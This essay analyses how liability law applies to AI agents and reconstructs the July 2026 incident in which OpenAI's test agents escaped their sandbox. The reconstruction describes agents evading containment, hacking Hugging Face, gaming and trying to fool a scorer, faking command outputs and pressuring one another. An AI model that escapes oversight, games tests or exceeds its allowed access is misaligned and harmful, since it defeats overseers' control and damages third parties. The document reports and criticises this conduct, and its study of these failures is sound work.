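Both countries first have to decide whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan reports that no American state court has clearly settled this. Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) describes an online gambling app that one state classified as a product and another did not. The article it summarizes, by Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University, adds that the usual test is hard to apply to AI because AI exhibits behaviour, while a traditional product has a fixed condition that an expert can examine.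 The British act was written with physical goods in mind, and lawyers doubt that it covers downloaded software. Ramakrishnan notes that even where software is a product, the rules may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

There is still a good argument for treating AI as a product. American judges developed strict product liability in the mid-20th century because buyers could no longer judge how goods were made. Another Lawfare article quotes Justice Roger Traynor of California, who pointed out that manufacturing processes were often valuable secrets. A stranger harmed by an AI agent knows even less about how its developer trained it.

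### Animals: what the keeper knew

American law treats dogs and other domestic animals as safe until there is a reason to think otherwise. Many courts follow the Restatements, summaries of the law by a body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under the Restatement, the keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable if three things are true:

- the animal had a dangerous tendency that was unusual for its kind
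- the keeper knew of it or had reason to know
- the harm came from that tendency

If a pet's owner didn't know the animal was dangerous, the victim has to prove negligence. Many states have dropped this knowledge requirement for dog bites. In California, for example, the owner is liable even for a dog's first bite.

England's Animals Act 1971 also makes the keeper's knowledge decisive, but it requires actual knowledge. It does, however, cover behaviour that is normal for the species in particular circumstances. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), three frightened horses broke out of a properly fenced field and ran onto a main road, where one collided with a car. The House of Lords decided, by three votes to two, that the owners had to pay because they knew that any horse may bolt in a panic.

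The two versions could give opposite results for AI. Suppose nearly all agents sometimes get around a restriction when it stops them from finishing a task. That tendency would be normal for agents, so the American rule would not make the keeper strictly liable. An English judge who followed the horse case could hold the keeper strictly liable, because the keeper knew about the tendency.

A rule based on knowledge also gives developers a reason not to look for problems. When Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes altered a programmer's tests, it documented its own knowledge of the tendency. Ramakrishnan worries that liability of any kind will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, even though society depends on them to do both. The words "had reason to know" in the American rule reduce this problem a little, since a developer can't escape liability by ignoring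 obvious signs.

The keeper of a wild animal can be liable even without knowing it was dangerous. In the United States, the keeper is strictly liable if the animal belongs to a kind that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. The English test is similar, but it depends on whether the species is commonly domesticated in the British Isles, and it also covers species that rarely do harm if the harm is likely to be severe.

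Training an animal well is no defence if its species is dangerous. In a 1957 English case, a small dog barked at a circus elephant, which chased it and knocked down a booth with two people inside. The judge accepted that the elephant was about as tame as a cow, but the circus still had to pay because elephants are dangerous as a species. If a court treated advanced AI this way, a developer could not defend itself by showing that its system had passed many safety tests.

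*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a Harvard team's proposal, based on medieval English animal law, to sort AI systems by how much risk they pose and whether anyone can answer for them. New York City's business chatbot, which told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, counts as a Pomeranian because it makes mistakes but the city is responsible for them. Software that decides which emergency patients doctors see first counts as a pit bull and needs closer regulation. An open-weight model that thousands of people have modified is like a fox, which people tolerate although nobody owns it. Dangerous agents with no accountable owner count as wolves.

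Farrar describes the July 2026 break-ins as one version of the wolf scenario. That seems wrong by the scheme's own test, because OpenAI owned and ran the agents. The agents were more like a pit bull that got out, so the scheme would hold OpenAI responsible.

### Explosives and germs: abnormally dangerous activities

Anyone who blasts rock with dynamite in the United States generally pays for the damage, however carefully they set the charge. The Restatement of 2010 calls an activity abnormally dangerous, an older term being "ultrahazardous", if it meets two conditions:

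1. It creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
2. It is not in common use.

Many courts still apply an older list of six factors, which also includes whether the activity suits the place and how much the community gains from it.

The first condition is harder to meet than it may look. In 1979 a toxic chemical called acrylonitrile leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. A federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability because ordinary care would have prevented the leak. Judge Richard Posner added that the test applies to activities, not substances, so the court had to decide whether moving the chemical by rail was abnormally dangerous.

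English law has no general rule of strict liability for dangerous activities. During the Second World War, a shell exploded in a munitions factory and injured an inspector named Read. The House of Lords rejected her claim in 1946 because she hadn't shown negligence, and *Rylands v Fletcher* applies only when something dangerous escapes from the defendant's land. Later judges limited that rule to extraordinary uses of land that carry an exceptionally high risk, and excluded personal injury. A lawyer who compares AI to a munition may therefore gain almost nothing in an English court, even though the same comparison may help a lot in an American one.

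Dangerous germs also raise the question of how far the duty to pay extends. In 1965 an English court considered a claim by a firm of auctioneers that had lost business when the authorities closed the local cattle markets. The firm alleged that a foot-and-mouth virus had escaped from a research institute. The judge held that even if the institute had been careless, it owed a duty only to people whose property was at risk, such as farmers whose cattle might catch the disease, so the auctioneers got nothing. If an AI worm shut down one large supplier, many companies would be in the auctioneers' position.

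### Storms: the act of God defence

The tornado comparison would help the defendant, because it suggests the defence of act of God. This covers natural events, with no human cause, that nobody could reasonably have foreseen or guarded against. In 1872 exceptionally heavy rain burst the banks of some ornamental lakes in Cheshire, and the flood carried away four county bridges. The rain counted as an act of God, so the owner was not liable under *Rylands v Fletcher*. English and Scottish judges have rarely accepted the defence since, and American courts generally reject it if the defendant's own carelessness contributed to the harm. The Animals Act doesn't include it, so if a storm in England blows open a tiger's cage and the tiger injures someone, the keeper is still liable.

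An AI agent's behaviour isn't a natural event, so the defence should fail. But a developer can make a similar argument, that the agent acted on its own and nobody could have expected what it did. A 2025 California law cited by Ramakrishnan prevents defendants from avoiding civil liability by claiming that the AI acted autonomously.

### One accident under every rule

Suppose a freight company asks an AI agent to find out when a shipment will arrive. The agent can't open the port's timetable, so it gets into the port's network through a flaw nobody knew about and corrupts the program that tracks containers. The port closes for three days and loses $50 million. It has no contract with the freight company or the agent's developer, and the developer took every reasonable precaution.

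| Comparison | What decides the case | United States | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool (negligence) | Whether the developer took reasonable care | The port bears the loss | The port bears the loss |
| Tool (product liability) | Whether the agent is a defective product | Depends on the state and on proof of a defect | The port bears the loss, because its property is commercial |
| Dog | What the keeper knew about the agent | The keeper pays if the tendency was known and unusual for agents | The keeper pays if it knew agents do this when blocked |
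| Tiger | Whether agents are a dangerous kind | The keeper pays | The keeper pays |
| Explosives | Whether the activity is abnormally dangerous | The developer pays if the court accepts the label | The port probably bears the loss |
| Tornado | Whether the cause was natural | No defence, so another rule decides | No defence, so another rule decides |

The table assumes that corrupted data counts as damage to property, which lawyers could dispute.

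The animal rules also require a court to decide who the keeper is. The developer of a hosted model could well be the keeper, because it is more like a kennel that hires out dogs than a breeder that sells them. With an open-weight model, the keeper is more likely to be whoever runs the copy, such as the freight company.

Under a negligence rule, the port bears the loss because the developer has done nothing wrong. The rule works this way in most accidents, though the result may seem harsh to the port. For example, a careful driver who skids on invisible ice and hits a fence doesn't have to pay for the damage.

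### What the rule does to a decision

The choice of rule also affects whether the accident happens at all. Suppose the developer knows before it supplies the agent that, even after reasonable care, there is a 2% chance of an accident costing $50 million. The expected loss from each deployment is

0.02 × $50 million = $1 million

The developer expects the deployment to make a $600,000 profit before any claims. It has taken reasonable care, so it won't have to pay for harm under a negligence rule, and it goes ahead. Potential victims bear the expected loss of $1 million, leaving society as a whole $400,000 worse off on average.

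Under strict liability, the developer's expected result is

$600,000 − $1 million = −$400,000

so it doesn't deploy the agent. It would go ahead only if it could raise the price by more than $400,000 or reduce the chance of an accident below 1.2%.

Strict liability also rewards safety measures that a court wouldn't know to require. Perhaps the developer's engineers know of a change that costs $100,000 and lowers the chance of an accident to 0.8%. No outsider has heard of it, so the port's lawyers could not easily show that omitting it was negligent. Under strict liability, the change reduces the developer's expected bill from $1 million to $400,000, leaving an expected profit of $100,000, so the developer makes the change and deploys a safer agent.

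Judge Hand's formula could also cover the decision to deploy if courts treated not deploying as a precaution, but they rarely do. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of someone who runs over a pedestrian in a large SUV. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk.

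### The argument for calling advanced AI abnormally dangerous

Weil thinks courts should treat developing the most advanced AI like keeping a tiger or blasting with dynamite. Nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe, so a company can follow the industry's best practices and still leave a serious risk. If a developer runs all the standard tests and a user then gets around the safeguards to run a huge internet scam, the developer is unlikely to be liable for negligence, even if its engineers knew the safeguards might not hold. Weil would make developers pay for such harm because they know more about their systems than any regulator and are best placed to decide whether a model is ready. After the July break-ins, he was still arguing that the law needed to change, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026).

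Keith Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, focuses on more ordinary harms, such as hacks and scams, in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026). He accepts AI companies' claims that their models are getting better at breaking into systems and that no safeguard is perfect. He would let a victim recover the full amount from either the company hosting the model or the person using it. Juries would no longer have to work out from the latest research what a careful developer should have done. Porcaro admits that the argument might fail in court because the rule for ultrahazardous activities has traditionally covered injuries and damaged property, not stolen data or lost money. State legislatures could extend the rule to cover those losses.

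Deven Desai, who objected to headlines about rogue agents, makes the same comparison to explosives. Desai's November 2026 article *'Strict liability'* aims to move the risk from the public to the companies that hope to get rich from AI. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether a negligence rule is enough, for companies that use agents as well as those that build them, if reasonable care can't remove the danger.

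Porcaro calls the OpenAI case a perfect example because the company tested an advanced model with few safeguards. But that sounds like carelessness, and Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. By Posner's reasoning about the leaking tank car, that makes it a negligence case. A better example for Porcaro would be an agent that escaped from a laboratory where everyone had taken proper care.

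### Objections

The second condition of the Restatement's test, that the activity not be in common use, may be the hardest to meet. Millions of people use AI agents for ordinary work, and the law does not treat driving as abnormally dangerous, partly because so many people drive. Supporters of strict liability can reply that only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. However, the Restatement's own commentary treats power lines as being in common use, even though only the electricity company runs them, because they are everywhere and nearly everyone benefits from them. If AI becomes as widespread as electricity, the case for strict liability under this test will weaken, regardless of how dangerous AI is.

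The label may also be too broad. A spam filter and an agent trained to break into computers are both AI, but a rule written for one would make no sense for the other. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends strict liability for only some kinds of AI harm and lighter rules for uses that prove safe, which might include self-driving cars. Posner's point suggests that a court could apply strict liability to a specific activity, such as testing a model's hacking skills with its safeguards removed, rather than to AI in general. A negligence trial focuses on the choices made by the people who build AI, and a contributor to Lawfare objects that strict liability and comparisons to wild animals draw attention away from those people and their choices.

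Many critics worry most that liability would prevent useful work. *How Should AI Liability Work*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, warns that lawsuits could end the dynamism of American software, which developed behind what it calls an implicit "liability wall". Weil answers that if a system's benefits exceed its risks, customers will pay a higher price and the developer can cover the claims.

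That works only if the developer can charge for the benefits. Suppose the agent in the example also finds and reports flaws in free software, which saves strangers $700,000. Society now gains on balance:

$600,000 + $700,000 − $1 million = $300,000

Under strict liability, the developer still expects to lose $400,000 because the strangers pay it nothing, so it doesn't deploy. Ramakrishnan makes this argument in general terms and prefers negligence partly because it can take benefits to strangers into account. He would also make negligence easier to prove. If a model clearly malfunctioned, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

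Paying victims can also have side effects. The economist Joshua Gans studied a model in which attackers and defenders buy the same AI service. Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026) reports that compensation weakens defence and raises attackers' profits, so making the provider fully liable isn't always best. A port that expects full compensation has less reason to repair its network. Courts can limit this effect by reducing awards to careless victims.

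Finally, liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. If the developer in the example has just $20 million in assets and insurance, the most it can expect to lose is

0.02 × $20 million = $400,000

The company still expects a profit of $200,000, so it deploys the agent even under strict liability. A large company is in the same position if the disaster is large enough. According to the nonprofits' complaint discussed below, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe caused by AI.

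Weil proposes to deal with this through punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. Suppose an AI running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer bad side effects. The harm is limited, but the same kind of behaviour in a more capable system might have caused a disaster. The court would charge the company for that risk as well. If one disaster would cost $10 trillion and there are 1,000 such near misses for every disaster, each near miss should cost the company

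$10 trillion / 1,000 = $10 billion

A very large company could pay that. If there are only ten near misses per disaster, the company should owe $1 trillion for each, and the method fails. Weil accepts this limit. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he agreed that nobody can sue after human extinction or a disaster that destroys the courts.

His proposal also faces legal obstacles. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and English courts award them only in a few situations. Legislators could instead require developers to carry insurance, as *Insuring emerging risks* recommends for some uses, but an insurer can also run out of money. Ramakrishnan thinks that for the largest risks, liability can't replace rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

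Another objection comes from Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, who argued that AI's norms were too new for courts to rely on existing accident law. Weil responds to him in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). New norms are a real difficulty for negligence, since a jury needs some idea of what careful developers do. They matter less for strict liability, where the jury doesn't have to decide whether anyone was careful.

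### The lawsuits of 2026

The two most ambitious suits against AI companies in 2026 avoid most of these rules. Both seek mainly to change what the companies do.

California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the break-ins. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws. The first is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. The state claims that OpenAI promised secure testing and constant monitoring and provided neither. The second is public nuisance law, which covers conditions that endanger or interfere with a whole community. By suing under this law, the state is in effect comparing OpenAI to a polluter. In 2017 a California appeals court used it to make three companies help pay to remove old lead paint from people's homes.

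According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. That is close to an accusation of negligence, and jurors may find it persuasive. Jorge Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, suggests that jurors may treat even an AI's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable evidence of poor safeguards.

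Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replied that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, and that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. But if the problem is common to the whole industry, that may support the argument that the activity is abnormally dangerous.

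Four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies four days earlier, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which Public Citizen and two other groups joined, argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and know it. That argument comes close to meeting the first condition of the test for abnormally dangerous activities. But the groups sue only under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs seek an injunction but not damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices they call unlawful include building AI that improves itself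 and developing superintelligence. By November 13, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response.

The closest thing to a ruling on these comparisons came in a case about a chatbot. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character Technologies over her teenage son's suicide, and accepted that its chatbot app could be a product for some of her claims. Ramakrishnan thinks the argument for treating the app as a product is weaker than the court supposed. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle that case and four similar ones, so none of them will lead to an appeal ruling on whether a chatbot is a product.

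## The July 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents, tested against each comparison

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also broke into OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI published its account on August 26 in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published the findings of their outside inquiry for the research groups METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

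### The test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI turned off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet.

Some of the tasks are impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore

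(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one of the others.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unnamed research model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public.

### The attack

The trouble began in May, during training, when agents started leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. By the end of that month some had reached the internet, and an internal team had noticed. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents taking the ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. A week later the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, erasing the notes, and resumed testing on July 7.

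The next day agents found new ways to reach the internet and leave messages. One agent stuck on an impossible task posted a request for ideas, and 53 agents posted more than a thousand messages within three hours. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A few acted as coordinators, one of which sent hundreds of assignments.

Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so they could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead, they spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and some went to Hugging Face for clues about how it worked.

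On July 10 an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet. On July 11 agents began running commands on the company's servers, and about 700 agents eventually joined the attack. They ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for other systems. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports that they also used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13 and announced the attack on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected.

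OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face because of a different break-in. On July 19, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and set off an alert. The next day, investigators connected them to the attack.

| Event | Date | Days until OpenAI made the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet | Late May | About 55 |
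| Security alert about agents taking ExploitGym | June 27 | 23 |
| Agents regain internet access | July 8 | 12 |
| First commands on Hugging Face's servers | July 11 | 9 |
| Hugging Face announces the attack | July 16 | 4 |

OpenAI then stopped the test, shut down the research models and paused some of its training. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models when they use tools in training or tests. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken.

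### How much the investigators could see

The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited them to seven questions and to events up to July 13, and it could remove confidential details from their report. They couldn't run the main research model themselves, and they didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

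Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, so the number of messages is more certain than the reasons for sending them.

An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It listed the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The Decoder reported in July that the agents broke in to steal solutions, but that seems to have been the main motive for only a minority.

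### Acting beyond instructions

Someone who thought of the agents as tools would have expected those with impossible tasks to fail and stop. Each agent had instructions to use only the flaw it had been given, and the investigators found none that concluded attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. Many wrote that it wasn't. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

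A defender of the tool view could reply that OpenAI asked its agents to hack and they did, only against the wrong target. That is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible, but someone who knew the agents' design and instructions still couldn't have predicted the target.

Copies of the same model also made different choices. A few agents read the messages, called the attack unethical and refused to take part. One of the attacking agents asked the group whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, but dropped the idea when another attacker objected that this would manipulate a real person.

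### The reward the agents had learned

Someone who compared the agents to the dog on the Seine would have expected them to repeat whatever training had rewarded. OpenAI's review of its training records supports this. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, tested the limits of the system and shared data with other agents. One agent was supposed to recreate a program but found a way to copy the original, and training rewarded it. OpenAI says such rewards may have contributed to the July attack, but nobody outside the company has checked this.

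Unlike the dog, which got its steak, the agents could not have raised their scores by attacking Hugging Face. They were pursuing a reward they had imagined from reading about the test. An owner who knows exactly what a dog gets rewarded for can make a fair guess at what it will do next. To predict what its agents would do, OpenAI would also have needed to know what they believed about the scorer.

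Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to end their own work, so that others could learn how the scorer operated. For these experiments, coordinators looked for agents with little computing time left, and sometimes pressured reluctant ones. Belyaev's foxes, by contrast, snarled at each other over a handler's attention. OpenAI thinks the agents cooperated because it had trained its models to work in teams, and the habit carried over to agents that were supposed to be working alone. If so, the cooperation was learned behaviour too, but a trainer who studied one animal at a time would not have seen it.

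### Restricting who holds the model

The munition comparison highlights theft and dishonest buyers, but neither played a part in the break-ins. OpenAI had built the research model lawfully, and only a small number of its employees used it. OpenAI would have passed a licensing check that looked only at who held the model.

OpenAI, the lawful holder, was running its models with fewer precautions than its customers get. It later found that agents taking ExploitGym were more than a hundred times less likely to attack surrounding systems when they ran with the software and standing instructions it uses for the public. A hundredfold reduction would have left seven attackers instead of 700. The real effect is hard to estimate because agents drew each other into the attack, but seven agents could hardly have mounted one on this scale.

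Rules about how to handle a dangerous material would have been more useful than rules about who may have it. People test explosives far from houses, and OpenAI could have run ExploitGym on computers with no connection to anything else. Limiting who had the model did help after the attack, because OpenAI could lock up the weights.

### Warnings, and how the attack ended

OpenAI had much more warning than the tornado comparison implies. The June alert came two weeks before the first commands on Hugging Face's servers, whereas American forecasters aim to give 13 minutes' warning of a tornado. But the staff on call let the test continue, and the leaders who handled the July crash didn't know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI also had software for monitoring models' written reasoning but wasn't running it on this test. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security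 team more than a day before the breach. Tornado forecasters often lack the information they need, whereas the information existed at OpenAI but no one used it to stop the test.

Unlike a tornado, the attack didn't die out on its own, though at one point it seemed to. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators the investigators identified. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that some outside process shut the agents down. Other agents continued until Hugging Face removed their access, and the attack on OpenAI's own systems went on for another week, until staff intervened.

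The comparison is more accurate about causes. OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, agents that could keep working for days, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. This fits Perrow's theory of accidents well, since none of these factors was especially dangerous alone.

### Coordination without copying

A virus copies itself, but neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators describe an agent copying its own weights to another computer. On this evidence, the reproduction number for self-copying was zero. The number of agents grew because OpenAI launched more of them on July 10 and 11. The attackers put small control programs on Hugging Face's servers, but these only carried out commands and contained no model.

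Participation did spread a little like an infection. The number of agents posting on the main message board went from one to 53 in the first three hours, doubling about every half hour. Three hours later it was 76, a doubling time of nearly six hours. Growth may have slowed because most of the agents likely to find the board had already found it. It picked up again when OpenAI launched new batches of agents, as an epidemic does when people with no immunity move into a town.

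Quarantine would therefore have worked even though nothing was copying itself. If the agents couldn't have written to a shared store, they would have had no board to find, and each would have faced its own impossible task alone.

### What people had foreseen

Researchers knew before July that agents cheat on tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 incidents from public sources, as well as more than 100 solutions to test tasks that METR judged to be cheating. OpenAI had seen its own agents exchange messages in May, and ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI had not expected these known problems to occur together among hundreds of agents.

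Testing agents in isolation would not have revealed the danger, because an agent's chance of misbehaving depended heavily on whether it was in contact with other agents. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If the number was 20,000, only 6% of them used the message board. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

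### What spread

Neither account reports that any weights left OpenAI. Credentials, working methods and orders spread instead, and they outlasted the agents that produced them. On July 19, agents running on a different research model found keys that earlier agents had left in the shared store and used them to regain administrator access. Farooqui described this problem, in which a group of agents keeps its abilities after its members are gone.

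The habit of leaving messages also persisted after OpenAI erased the first message board. OpenAI had done this by July 6, but the research model had done some of its training while the board existed, and erasing the board didn't change what the model had learned. Its agents built another board within two days of the restart.

### What people could undo

Within hours of understanding what was happening, OpenAI had deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. It then rebuilt the affected cluster. The last version of the research model kept running until July 29.

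Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had altered the public models and datasets on its site, and the company could replace stolen credentials. But it couldn't undo the exposure of private data, because the agents had copied some of it into public datasets, where strangers might have downloaded it before anyone took it down.

The outside investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of AI services to analyse roughly a week of activity.

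### A warning, a security failure or a human decision

OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot". The agents found previously unknown flaws, divided up the work and went from one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours. OpenAI expects other models, including open-weight ones, to have similar abilities soon. Amodei starts from the same events when he forecasts a much more destructive swarm.

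That forecast is an inference about future models, and the July agents had obvious weaknesses. They got in each other's way, trusted messages from strangers and failed to fool the scorer. They also made little effort to hide from people. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents faked the recorded results of commands, but these were small trials meant to deceive the scorer. The investigators caution that they could have missed better fakes.

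Others see a failure of ordinary security. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* separates what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. The system permitted a lot, since many agents shared one set of login details, staff let the test continue after an alert, and the monitoring was off. Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that known methods would have prevented the break-in looks right if they mean isolation and monitoring. Installing every available update would not have been enough, because some of the flaws had no fix yet.

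OpenAI's account also gives some support to critics of the word "rogue", such as Nguyen and Desai. People chose to remove safeguards, let the agents run for days and restart the tests on July 7. The agents weren't rebelling in any obvious sense, since they were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set. But these human decisions explain why the attack was possible better than they explain what the agents then did. No person chose Hugging Face as a target, and one agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code there went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

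These readings are mostly compatible, and the security failure best explains why the attack happened when and where it did. But if poor security were the whole explanation, such incidents should become rare once companies take better precautions.

### Was July typical?

On July 28 OpenAI said it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). Around the same time, CTech carried a Reuters report that OpenAI's review had found more cases of agents escaping their test environments. A source said none of these agents was believed to have left OpenAI's own network.

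In September outside researchers described about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this. Researchers believed these agents were a separate group that had permission to use the web, according to Fortune (2026). Reuters then counted ten more websites that agents had used to communicate. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* compares those posts to spam and notes that the agents hadn't hacked the sites.

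OpenAI said it had considered the wiki episode similar to misbehaviour it had already reported, and that the industry had no clear standard for what to disclose (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Congressman Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI after the July attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer, according to another Fortune article (2026).

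These cases suggest that the July break-ins were unusual for their scale and the harm they did, but not for agents escaping test environments or sending one another unauthorized messages. Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped from test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Calculating a rate from such counts requires the number of runs, and even for July, OpenAI withheld some of the figures on how many agents it had launched and how long they could run.
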